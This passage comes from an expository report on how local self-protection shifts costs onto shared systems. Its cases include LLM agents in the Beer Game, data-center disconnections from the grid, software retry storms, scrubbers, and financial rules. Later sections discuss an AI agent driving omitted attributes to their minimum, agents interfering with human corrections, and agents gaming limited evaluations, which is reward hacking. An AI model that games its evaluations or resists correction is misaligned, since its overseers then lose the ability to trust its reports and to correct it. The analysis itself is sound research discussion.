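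They blame a flawed ordering policy, such as overreacting to unfilled orders or ignoring beer in transit. This cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent that always made the same mistakes would produce the same bad game every time. The winning answer must still have varied from one vote to the next, so the chain still had errors to amplify.

Sharing information helped the agents, but some kinds helped more than others. Sharing current customer demand lowered costs for all four models, by 7 to 38 percent. Adding five weeks of sales history and a volatility analysis helped GPT-4o mini, whose costs fell 69 percent, but the more advanced models did worse than with current demand alone. Sharing inventory and shipment information, which usually helps people, helped the agents little and often worsened the bullwhip effect.

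The wording of the objective mattered too. GPT-4o mini's costs fell 44 percent when the instructions changed from minimizing "total costs" to minimizing a weighted average of inventory and backlog costs. Long and colleagues describe the effect on advanced models as negligible, but in their figures, costs rose 22 percent for GPT-5 mini and 70 percent for Qwen.

The budget cap was the simplest remedy. In the 25-week game, it limited spending to twice total customer demand, which prevented agents from placing enormous orders when they ran short. Qwen's average cost fell 22 percent, and the cost of its worst game fell 45 percent. The standard deviation of its costs fell from 26 to 12 percent of the average. But setting such a cap requires a good estimate of demand, because agents cannot respond to a real surge if the cap is too low.

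#### Training one model or four

Long and colleagues also trained Qwen with group relative policy optimization, in which the model plays several games under the same conditions and training makes the decisions that led to lower costs more likely. After training on randomly generated demand, the model played the standard 25-week game 30 times. Its average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, its worst result fell from 2,847 to 1,353, and the run-to-run variation halved. Adding the budget cap improved the results only slightly more.

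In that version, one model learned from the experience of all four firms, and a copy of it then ran each firm. When Long and colleagues instead trained a separate model for each firm to lower that firm's own costs, the models failed to coordinate, and the chain performed worse than with no training.

Long and colleagues tried rewards based on total costs and rewards based on each firm's own costs. Their best results came from each firm's own costs, counted from each decision to the end of the game, which weakens their conclusion that training works best when it uses the costs of the whole system. The failed version also based rewards on each firm's own costs, but it trained a separate model for each of the four firms, while the successful version trained one model for all of them. Pooling may have helped because the model had four times as much experience to learn from, or because all four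 firms ended up following compatible rules. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

### Giving one firm a better agent

*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models reproduce the bullwhip effect. It tested GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 alongside two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Customers bought a random number of cases between 0 and 8 each week, and each setup ran for 32 games of 20 weeks. Order variance increased along the chain by 74 to 82 percent, and the reasoning models amplified it about as much as the others. The reasoning models did keep costs lower, and a team of GPT-5 agents had costs 12 percent lower than a GPT-4.1 team.

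These results are compatible with those of Long and colleagues, because an agent can outperform the average human team and still amplify swings in its customers' orders. Long and colleagues noted in their earlier article that newer models often used the order-up-to rule, which produces the bullwhip effect in the formula.

Jiang and colleagues then gave one firm a stronger model and left the weaker one in charge of the other three. When the stronger model ran the wholesaler, distributor or factory, it cut that firm's costs by shifting risk onto its neighbors, and the total cost of the chain rose above its original level. Upgrading the retailer had no such effect, and upgrading all four firms lowered total costs.

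Jiang and colleagues describe the agents as self-interested, but a simpler reading is that each followed an instruction to minimize cost without information about the rest of the chain. A better agent could use its local information more fully, but it still could not determine how its orders affected the others.

The pattern disappeared when every agent could see every firm's stock and unfilled orders. Costs also fell for teams made up entirely of reasoning models, by 16 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 27 percent for GPT-5. This seems to contradict the finding by Long and colleagues that inventory data helped little. However, the shared-information instructions also told the agents to make "globally optimal decisions", so some of the improvement may have come from this new goal.

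Firms may not need to share information with the whole chain. In *LLM-based Agents in Supply Chain Games* (2026), by Jiang, Hong and colleagues, sharing between just two neighboring firms helped about as much as full sharing. In *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025), agents also tell each other how their orders would change under different conditions. In a 20-round Beer Game, this lowered total costs from $7,300 to $4,251, and the chain settled within 3 or 4 rounds instead of more than 10.

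Most of these tests used models from 2025 or earlier. *AI agents simulated a supply chain and lost to humans*, published by the company Happily.ai in June 2026, used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, to design the experiment, but a smaller, unnamed model placed the orders. Over 32 weeks, four AI teams cost 2.6 times as much as two human teams. The AI retailers' largest weekly orders averaged 16 cases, and the factories' averaged 59. Over the full 36-week game, the retailers bore only 14 percent of the AI teams' costs, compared with 37 percent for the distributors. The test is weak evidence about AI and human ability, since it was a single session and some of the people had played before, but it shows how unevenly the costs can fall.

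Newer models can also write an ordering rule once instead of choosing every order. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) examines a rule that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for a firm that loses sales when it runs out of stock. The rule estimates how much usable stock will remain just before a new order arrives, adjusts for uncertainty and orders up to a target without exceeding a physical limit. A fixed rule gives the same order in the same circumstances, so it would remove the randomness behind agent bullwhip. It could still amplify swings in demand, which a single-firm inventory problem does not test.

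### When a firm shifts costs on purpose

The bullwhip effect often benefits nobody. If average demand is constant, reacting to random changes is a mistake that makes the forecasts of the shop with the five-week average about 10 percent less accurate and also hurts its supplier. If average demand can change, updating the forecast helps the shop but also causes some of the erratic ordering that its supplier has to handle.

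During a shortage, a shop may deliberately exaggerate its order to get a larger share of the supply. If a supplier has 100 cases of beer, two shops each order 80, and the supplier divides the beer in proportion to their orders, each shop gets 50. If one shop orders 160 instead, it takes 17 cases from the other, leaving them with 67 and 33. If both order 160, each gets 50 again, but the supplier now has orders for 320 cases instead of 160 and may expand production to meet demand that doesn't exist.

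A powerful buyer can also shift costs by paying later, without distorting any orders. Suppose it buys $1 million of goods a month and extends its payment terms from 30 to 90 days. The supplier must then finance an extra $2 million. If the buyer borrows at 5 percent and the supplier at 12 percent, the buyer saves $100,000 a year and the supplier loses $240,000. The supplier could also lose three months of sales instead of one if the buyer goes bankrupt. But if the supplier could borrow at a lower rate than the buyer, the change would lower the total financing cost, and a slightly higher price for the goods could leave both firms better off.

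A buyer that insists on frequent small deliveries can empty its own warehouse and look more efficient while its supplier stores the same goods instead. This reduces the total stock in the chain only if the supplier can share its stock among buyers. Suppose that four buyers each need 100 cases of safety stock and their demands vary independently. A supplier that serves all four from one pool needs only about 200 cases for the same protection, because their busy weeks rarely coincide. If each buyer requires the supplier to reserve 100 cases for it alone, the supplier still needs 400. The buyers' own inventory figures improve equally in both cases.

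## How self-protection by many units endangers a shared system

In a supply chain, a disturbance grows as it passes from one firm to the next. On a shared system, it can also grow because many units react to it at once, each protecting itself in a way that would do little harm if it acted alone. Data centers on a power grid react this way, and so does software that repeats failed requests.

### How a data center guards its supply

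A short circuit (a *fault*) on a transmission line lowers the nearby voltage until circuit breakers disconnect the line. That usually takes less than a tenth of a second, but computers and cooling equipment are sensitive even to brief dips. Data centers therefore install uninterruptible power supplies, which take over instantly.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the main types of backup power systems in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. One type runs the computers from batteries and returns them to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Another uses a spinning flywheel to generate power while a diesel engine starts, and the computers typically stay off the grid until someone reconnects them manually.

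Some sites also count dips. After a set number within a set time, typically three within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until staff reconnect it. The reasoning is presumably that a supply that has failed three times in a minute may soon fail for longer.

### Why losing load disturbs the grid

The generators on a grid spin in step, and their speed sets its frequency, which is 60 hertz in North America. When demand suddenly disappears, power plants briefly keep producing as much as before, and the surplus speeds up the machines. If $E$ is the energy stored in their rotation, $f_0$ the normal frequency and $\Delta P$ the surplus power, the frequency at first rises at the rate

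$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

If the machines store 1,200 gigawatt-seconds of energy and 3 gigawatts of demand disappears, the frequency climbs by 0.075 hertz every second until the plants reduce their output.

Voltage drops along heavily loaded lines, and utilities offset the drop with equipment such as capacitor banks. When demand disappears, the lines lose less voltage but the capacitors keep working, so the voltage rises.

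A data center that disconnects affects distant power plants through frequency and nearby data centers through voltage. Ting Labs, a company with 1.4 million electrical sensors, recorded both effects during the event of July 2026. The frequency rose across the Eastern Interconnection, the grid that covers most of eastern North America, while the large voltage swings stayed mostly in northern Virginia and Maryland.

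### Six faults in 82 seconds

On the evening of July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia. Many faults are temporary, so utilities program their lines to switch back on automatically, which they call *reclosing*. This fault was permanent, and every attempt to restore the line caused another dip. NERC's record gives the following sequence:

| Seconds after the first fault | Event | Length of dip (milliseconds) |
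|---|---|---|
| 0 | Arrester fails | 42 |
| 0.5 | Both ends of the line reclose | 66 |
| 15.9 | First end recloses | 58 |
| 21.3 | Second end recloses | 50 |
| 76.2 | First end recloses | 66 |
| 81.7 | Second end recloses | 59 |

During the dips, the voltage fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand, all from data centers, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. About 1,260 MW disconnected at the third dip, when the voltage had been low for a total of 0.17 seconds, and stayed off for hours.

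NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between reclosing and the counters. No 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would never have triggered. Egan and Choi (2026) report in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* that Dominion, the local utility, now asks large customers to ride through at least six reclosing attempts.

The frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 7 percent above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it. Neither deviation threatened the grid's reliability.

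### The larger loss of July 22, 2026

A second loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025, and a third, on July 22, 2026, was more than twice as large. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives the preliminary findings of Dominion and PJM, the largest US grid operator. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor pulled loose from its fitting, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. The timing of the attempts to reclose the line was almost the same as in 2024, with later attempts 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault.

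Data centers with a combined demand of 2,970 MW protected themselves by switching to backup power. This raised the voltage on the grid, which caused other data centers to protect themselves by disconnecting too, removing another 1,099 MW of demand.

PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 MW, which is less than the sum of the two drops. The available measurements differ:

| Measurement | Before (MW) | After (MW) | Drop (MW) |
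|---|---|---|---|
| Two losses in Dominion's timeline | – | – | 4,069 |
| Demand in Dominion's zone | 17,448 | 13,579 | 3,869 |
| Demand across PJM | 99,984 | 96,205 | 3,779 |

The first row adds up the demand that left, while the other two compare total demand at two moments. Total demand also changes when other customers use more power, or when some data centers return before others leave. The times also differ, with PJM recording its low point at 7:56:45 and Dominion's timeline putting the second loss at 7:57:40. Wharton does not reconcile the figures, so "about 3,800" is best read as an estimate of how much demand was missing at once.

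The grid stayed stable again. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, and PJM brought supply and demand back within the required limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 allowed. Some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, operators took further steps to lower the voltage, and the data centers returned within half an hour. Henry (2026), in *Large Load Risk*, notes that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal.

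PJM now describes the event as more serious than it first did. In August, *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* (PJM Inside Lines) reported no significant effect on reliability. In November, as PJM sought approval for new rules, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026) said the event had posed "serious threats". Both descriptions can fit a near miss, but the second also supports PJM's case for the rules.

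### Why the sites left together

The protection at the data centers did its job. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services and writes in a personal capacity, makes this point in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. Inside each building, the switch to backup was a success, and no individual setting was wrong. (There was at least one exception to this tidy picture in 2026, when a data center fed current back into the fault.)

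Savalia traces the problem partly to companies that copied the same reference designs from campus to campus. Copying makes a very large simultaneous loss more likely. Suppose 60 data centers draw 50 MW each, and each has a 10 percent chance of disconnecting during a fault. The average loss is 300 MW either way. If the sites respond independently, the chance of losing 1,000 MW or more is less than one in a million. If they have identical settings and experience the same dip, there is a 10 percent chance of losing all 3,000 MW.

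Each owner faces the same odds in both cases. The danger would not show up in a site's own records, because the combined loss occurs only at the level of the grid.

PJM and Savalia disagree about what went wrong. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centers are "too sensitive" to voltage and disconnect too early. He compared them to wind and solar plants, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances. Savalia blames a lack of coordination, since the counters did not account for the utilities' normal reclosing practice.

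The 2024 event supports Savalia, because 84 percent of the lost demand left at the third dip. The 2026 event gives Bernabeu a stronger case, because about a quarter of the departures came in the second wave, which high voltage caused. Investigators have not published how much of the first wave came from counters.

The costs also fall unevenly between data centers and the rest of the grid. Switching to batteries costs a data center almost nothing, while a rack of servers that loses power can be very expensive. An owner who weighs only those two costs will choose a cautious setting. When many data centers switch at once, power plants must cut their output quickly, and some may already be running as low as they can. The data centers can disturb the grid again when they suddenly reconnect.

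A quick switch to batteries is risk shifting by this report's test, because it makes the site safer and the grid less stable. The counters are partly a mistake, because running on diesel for hours after a line recloses three times does little for the owner. An owner who saw the utility's reclosing schedule might choose a different setting. Savalia asks utilities to publish those schedules for the lines that supply data centers.

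### What riding through would cost the operators

Some data centers can tolerate deep voltage dips. Google (2026) told ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, that its computers typically stay on grid power until the voltage falls to about 35 percent of normal. That would keep them connected through many faults, but the dips of 2024 went as low as 25 percent. The limits that the industry's trade group proposed in Texas would require a site to withstand a dip below 35 percent for only 0.02 seconds, half the length of the shortest dip in 2024.

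Cooling is harder to keep connected than computing. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) suggested exempting cooling equipment or applying the requirements to about 70 percent of a site's demand. It also warned that many existing sites and others under construction might struggle to comply. In comments a month earlier, the group objected to treating all data centers alike because their equipment and businesses differ.

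E&E News' *Texas takes aim at threat of 'cascading' outages* reports that developers said the Texas proposal could cost billions of dollars and require years of redesign. The estimate comes from the companies that would pay, but Savalia, who favors riding through disturbances, also considers the cost real. Disturbances would reach further into the building before the backup took over. Owners would have to install fault recorders, share their settings with grid planners and test the site with its computers running. Some changes need only new settings, while others take years, and some existing equipment cannot ride through at all.

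These costs give the operators a fair argument about who should pay and how soon, but the present settings still burden everyone else. ERCOT replied that the risk was immediate, because data centers and cryptocurrency mines account for most of the expected growth in Texas demand. PJM's director of system operations called the pattern "unsustainable" in PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026).

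### Repeated requests in software

Software can endanger a shared service by adding demand, rather than by withdrawing it as data centers do to the grid. A client program that gets no answer from a server within a set time often sends the request again. This works very well against random failures. If one request in 100 fails, four independent attempts all fail only once in 100 million. But if the server is failing because it is overloaded, every retry adds to its load.

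Retrying can still benefit the client. Suppose 600 clients each need one answer and the server can process only 300 requests, chosen at random. If each client sends one request, each has a 50 percent chance of getting an answer. A client that sends two copies raises its chance to about 75 percent and slightly lowers the others' chances. If every client sends two, each client's chance falls to 44 percent, because the server wastes some of its capacity answering the same client twice. Shops have a similar incentive to exaggerate their orders during a shortage.

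When several layers of software each retry failed requests, the retries multiply. Suppose a web page calls an ordering service, which calls a payment service, which calls a database, and each caller makes up to four attempts. If the database is down, a single click sends 4 requests to the ordering service, 16 to the payment service, and 64 to the database. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) identifies this exponential growth as the main danger. If only one layer retried, the database would receive 4 requests.

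It is less clear how often real systems are set up this way. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* searched 200 open-source projects and found retry code in 23, but all 200 were written mainly in Python, so the sample is weak evidence about large commercial services.

AI agents could add another layer. If an agent calls a failing tool four times, and each call passes through the three layers above, the database may receive 256 requests. This figure is hypothetical, as there is little public evidence so far that agents have caused an outage this way.

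### Overload that outlasts its cause

A retry storm can continue after the original problem is gone. Computer scientists call this a *metastable failure*, in which a temporary trigger pushes a system into a bad state and a feedback loop keeps it there.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a server that can handle about 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. A brief slowdown makes clients time out, and each sends its request again, which raises the load to 560. Answers remain late, so the retries continue even after the server is back at full speed. As long as every request arrives twice, new demand must fall below 150 a second before the server can catch up.

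*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026) models the same feedback with a server and a client program that resends unanswered requests every four steps. It also describes the standard way to classify these failures, by whether the trigger and the feedback loop each add work or reduce capacity. In the example above, the trigger reduces capacity and the retries add work.

The second wave of data centers leaving the grid in Virginia also came from a feedback loop, but that loop was limited because a site that has already left cannot leave again, whereas a client can keep retrying indefinitely.

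Metastable failures are rare overall but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages, according to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025). *The Ghost in the Datacenter* summarizes an earlier study of 22 such failures at 11 organizations. Retries helped sustain more than half of them, and at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Researchers already considered all 22 failures metastable, so these cases cannot show how often retries cause outages in general.

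Amazon's public account of one outage shows how self-protection and retries can together overload a shared system. On September 20, 2015, a brief network problem cut off some of the storage servers behind DynamoDB, its database service. Those servers then queried a central directory to find out which data they were responsible for. Servers that waited too long for a response stopped accepting customers' requests, a sensible precaution against serving the wrong data, but kept querying the directory. The retries overloaded the directory, so more servers stopped accepting requests, and about 55 percent of customers' requests failed.

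Engineers tried to add capacity to the directory, but it was too busy to process their commands. Almost three hours after the network problem, they paused the servers' requests to it, which reduced the load enough for them to add the capacity.

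## How hazards move into variables that nobody measures

When the Virginia data centers left the grid, operators saw the effect immediately because they monitor frequency and voltage continuously. Harm is harder to stop when it moves into an *unmonitored variable*, a quantity that matters but appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. Limiting one kind of harm can even push a unit toward a worse one.

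### Capping one channel and leaving another open

In the earlier worked example, a unit sent waste heat into the plant next door through a valve with setting $u$. Suppose it can also release an amount $w$ of heat into the stream that supplies the neighbor's cooling water, where nobody measures the temperature. The unit's cost is now $(1-u-w)^2$, plus a tiny penalty for using the stream. The neighbor's cost is $2u^2 + 5w^2$, so heat does more damage through the stream than through the valve.

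With no rules, the unit uses only the valve, which gives it a slightly lower loss, so it sets $u = 1$ and does harm of 2 to its neighbor. A regulator who knows only about the valve then caps $u$ at 1/3, the best setting in the original example. The unit releases about 2/3 into the stream instead. Its own loss stays close to zero, but the harm to its neighbor rises to about 2.44. Because the harm through the valve has fallen by 89 percent, the regulator can reasonably conclude that the rule worked.

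A looser cap would have helped:

| Cap on $u$ | Heat into stream | Harm through valve | Harm through stream | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 5/7 | 2/7 | 1.02 | 0.41 | 1.43 |
| 3/7 | 4/7 | 0.37 | 1.63 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 2.22 | 2.44 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The first bit of heat in a clean stream does little damage, so a cap of 5/7 lowers the harm by 29 percent. Any cap below 3/7 causes more harm than having no cap, but a regulator who doesn't know about the stream cannot tell where that threshold is.

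The unit switches only because using the stream costs it almost nothing. At a cost of 4/3 or more per unit of heat, it would stay within the cap of 1/3 and not use the stream.

### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a more general result about omitted quantities. In their model, the world has $L$ attributes, $s_1$ to $s_L$, and a person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute. The person gives an AI agent an objective that covers only $J < L$ of the attributes, and the agent increases that objective as far as the resources allow.

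If the agent settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, so it would not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their utility is the sum of these four values, whose squares can add up to at most 100. The system's objective includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality.

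Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being start at 7 each, which gives a utility of 16. As the system shifts resources toward revenue and engagement, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. Designers who checked only the early results would think the objective was good.

The damage in this example is limited, because pushing well-being below zero would free no resources. The main theorem covers cases where utility eventually falls below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the objective includes. It has two conditions:

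- Changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. This usually holds if each attribute becomes less valuable, or more expensive to raise, as it grows.
- At least one omitted attribute must have enough room to fall.

The first condition fails if adding one unit of revenue always removes one unit of well-being and the two are always worth the same, because the agent can then trade one for the other forever without lowering the total value. The theorem also describes where optimization ends but not how soon losses begin, so an agent that stops early may do only good.

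#### Two remedies

The first remedy is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in its objective is a real gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be difficult in practice because the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Penalties on change, which a later section covers, are an attempt to approximate this remedy.

The second remedy is for the person to update the objective regularly. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the agent could wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the person reacts. The only safe choice would be to turn it off at once. The prospects are better if the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only to free resources that it then uses. The person should then choose the $J$ attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility from each additional unit of resources:

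$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

In the content example, this equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' original objective is right at first. They should stop the system when all four attributes reach 5, but this requires them to track well-being, which they left out because it was hard to measure. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to respond and not interfere with their corrections.

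### Bonuses for measurable work

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied a similar problem with employees. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing and concentrate on the basic skills tested. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

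Suppose that a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they don't. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the value to the school of a little more effort on each, and let $c$ be the teacher's personal cost of effort. Subscripts on $c$ indicate second derivatives, so $c_{12}$ is positive if work on one task makes the other more burdensome. The best bonus per point of measured performance is

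$$b = \frac{V_1 - V_2\,c_{12}/c_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(c_{11} - c_{12}^2/c_{22}\right)}$$

where $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the random error in the test scores.

The ratio $c_{12}/c_{22}$ is the effort the teacher takes away from higher-order thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. Suppose the two are equally valuable. If the ratio is one-half, the numerator in the formula for the best bonus is half of what it would be if the tasks did not compete. If the ratio is 1, the best bonus is zero, even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

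The result reverses when the tasks support each other. If preparing a lesson on basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, $c_{12}$ is negative, and the school should pay a larger bonus than it would if the tasks were unrelated. Measuring one task therefore doesn't always harm the others. The case for a fixed wage also assumes that employees will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

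Holmstrom and Milgrom use the same reasoning to explain why contracts for home remodeling rarely reward finishing on time. The homeowner can measure a delay but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a bonus for speed would lead the contractor to neglect both. Commercial construction is more standardized, so buyers can specify and check its quality, and bonuses for finishing on time are common.

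An employer can also assign the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The first person can then earn a large bonus without neglecting anything. This works only if the tasks can be separated, which is doubtful for a teacher who covers measured and unmeasured skills in the same lesson.

### Limits on how often losses happen

A measure can cover the right quantity but omit an important aspect of it. Banks and investment funds, for example, often limit their *value at risk*, the loss they expect to exceed with only a small probability, such as 1 percent. Value at risk doesn't measure how far losses may exceed that amount.

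In 2001, Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, worked out how a rational investment manager would respond to such a limit. The manager maximizes expected utility but must satisfy

$$P(W_T \ge F) \ge 1 - p$$

where $W_T$ is final wealth, $F$ is a floor and $p$ is the permitted probability of ending below it.

The manager can buy protection against any outcome, but protection costs most for outcomes in which the whole market does badly. The rule treats a small breach of the floor the same as a ruinous one, so the cheapest way to comply is to insure against moderate losses and leave the worst outcomes uninsured. Because the insurance costs money, the manager has less left in those worst outcomes than without the rule.

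In one of Basak and Shapiro's examples, a rule allows a manager at most a 1 percent chance of ending the year with less than 90 percent of initial wealth. By their formulas, a manager who starts with $100 ends with at least $90 in 99 percent of cases. At the edge of the worst 1 percent, wealth drops abruptly to about $40, compared with about $45 without the rule.

Across the cases that Basak and Shapiro tabulate, the value-at-risk rule increased losses in the worst outcomes by only 1 to 10 percent. Managers under the rule often lost 2 to 10 times as much in those outcomes as managers under a limit on expected loss, although for some cautious investors the two were almost equal. An expected-loss limit takes into account the size of losses as well as their probability, so every additional dollar of loss counts and the manager buys some protection even against the worst outcomes.

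In this model the manager bears the losses, so the larger losses become risk shifting only if lenders, clients or taxpayers have to pay for them. The rule can also affect other investors directly. Managers close to the floor take bigger positions in stocks to have a chance of staying above it, and if many do so, the market becomes more volatile when prices are low.

The result depends on a market that sells protection against each outcome, so that the manager can choose which ones to insure. It also disappears if $p$ is zero, because no outcome is then allowed to fall below the floor.

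### Ships that wash their exhaust

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has limited sulfur in marine fuel to 0.5 percent worldwide since 2020, and the limit is 0.1 percent in special control areas. Ships can burn low-sulfur fuel, which costs more, or keep using conventional fuel and install a scrubber. *Life Stage-Dependent Toxicity and Interactions of Scrubber-Related Metal Mixtures in Marine Zooplankton* explains that a scrubber washes the exhaust with a liquid, usually seawater, to remove sulfur oxides and some of the particles. An *open-loop* scrubber discharges the used water into the sea untreated, while a *closed-loop* scrubber treats it first.

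#### Effects on sea life

Thor, Granberg and colleagues (2021), in *Severe Toxic Effects on Pelagic Copepods from Maritime Exhaust Gas Scrubber Effluents*, tested scrubber wash water from three ships in the North Sea on copepods, tiny crustaceans that drift in the plankton. The water contained high concentrations of heavy metals and of polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, compounds found in oil and soot. Even the lowest concentrations tested increased copepod deaths and impaired molting (1 percent for the open-loop scrubber, and 0.04 and 0.1 percent for the two closed-loop ones).

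*Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels*, a life-cycle comparison with measurements from a working ship, predicts that the water will be diluted at sea by a factor of "tens to hundreds of thousands" within minutes. A ten-thousandfold dilution would make the open-loop water 100 times weaker than in the copepod test, but the most toxic closed-loop water only 4 times weaker. Since Thor and colleagues found harm at every concentration they tested, their experiment doesn't establish a safe level.

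Dilution doesn't reduce the amount of metal that enters the sea, just as a taller smokestack doesn't reduce the amount of sulfur that enters the air. The life-cycle comparison puts the marine toxicity of the wash water at 0.7 grams per megajoule of fuel energy, expressed as the equivalent amount of a reference chemical. *Rebuttal to Correspondence on “Marine Scrubbers vs Low-Sulfur Fuels”* explains that a lower figure of 0.07 assumes a tenfold dilution. The lower figure may better describe conditions near the ship, but it is a poor guide to what builds up where many ships discharge.

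*Bridging marine microbiota ecology and IMO policy*, however, reports negligible effects on natural communities of marine microbes. This doesn't contradict the copepod results, since microbes may tolerate what kills copepods. The paper also argues that scrubbers, which the IMO is discussing as a transitional technology, are becoming less valuable.

#### The industry's reply and the new bans

The Clean Shipping Alliance, a group of shipping companies that support scrubbers, objected in November 2026 to Greenland's planned ban on scrubber discharge. According to Ship & Bunker's *Clean Shipping Alliance Questions Basis for Greenland Scrubber Discharge Ban* (2026), the group's director asked which risks Greenland had identified and said that caution could not replace the local risk assessment that the IMO recommends. He also argued that regulators should compare "complete fuel pathways" and not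 assume that the alternative fuel is harmless. That is reasonable, because low-sulfur fuel also harms the environment. But a complete comparison would include what scrubbers discharge into the water, whereas the sulfur limit that made scrubbers attractive covers only emissions to the air.

Governments are nevertheless restricting scrubber discharges. In June 2025, the countries of OSPAR, the environmental commission for the North-East Atlantic, adopted the first regional ban (The Maritime Executive, *Regional Ban on Scrubber Wash Among Environmental Steps Adopted by OSPAR*). Spain approved a stricter rule on November 17, 2026 (Ship & Bunker, *Spain to Ban Discharges from All Scrubber Types from July 2027*, 2026).

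| Place | Waters covered | Open-loop ban | Ban on other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Sweden and Finland | Territorial waters | July 2025 | 2029 |
| OSPAR region | Ports and inland waters | July 2027 | July 2029 |
| Spain | Ports, inland waters and designated anchorages | July 2027 | July 2027 |
| Greenland (backed by parliament) | Ports, inland and territorial waters | July 2027 | July 2029 |

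Ships in Spanish ports may keep their scrubbers if they store the wash water for disposal on land or switch temporarily to low-sulfur fuel. Either choice keeps the pollutants out of the harbor, and disposal on land can keep them out of the sea. But a ship can still discharge farther out, where the ban doesn't apply. That moves the pollution again, although probably to a better place, since open water dilutes it faster.

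By the test used for the smokestacks, scrubbers clearly improve the measured quantity, and they probably raise the risk to sea life in busy, sheltered waters. Whether they increase total harm depends on how one weighs cleaner air against dirtier water, and on what fuel ships would otherwise burn. Basic data are also missing. Stafford (2026), in *Greenland Backs Phased Ban on Cruise Ship Scrubber Discharges*, reports that cruise ships made 232 voyages to Greenland and nearby waters in 2025, but how many used scrubbers is unknown.

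### What more measurement can fix

If the regulator in the heat example discovers the stream, it can easily solve the problem by capping each channel. The lowest total cost is 0.59, with $u$ at 0.29 and $w$ at 0.12. This is slightly below the 0.67 possible with the valve alone, so the best solution makes a little use of even the more harmful channel.

The regulator could also measure the damage at the neighbor's plant, which would reflect heat arriving by any route, even an unknown one. This works best when the damage appears quickly and has one likely source. It would help little with wash water, whose effects may appear years later in a harbor that thousands of ships have visited.

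As AI agents get more tools, the number of things to check may grow faster than evaluators' capacity to check them. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to agents that use software tools. Each tool adds something to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact. Suppose 40 percent of pairs interact and evaluators can check two things per tool. They can then cover 20 of 28 things with 10 tools, but only 200 of 2,080 with 100 tools.

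Wang and Huang's model does not support their conclusion that agents will neglect unevaluated work more and more severely as tools multiply. In the model, an agent divides its effort based partly on what the evaluation rewards and partly on what its designers value. With no evaluation, the agent follows only the designers' values and divides its effort exactly as they would want. Low evaluation coverage is therefore not enough to cause severe neglect. The count of 2,080 may also overstate how much checking is needed, because one check of the final result can catch errors from many interactions.

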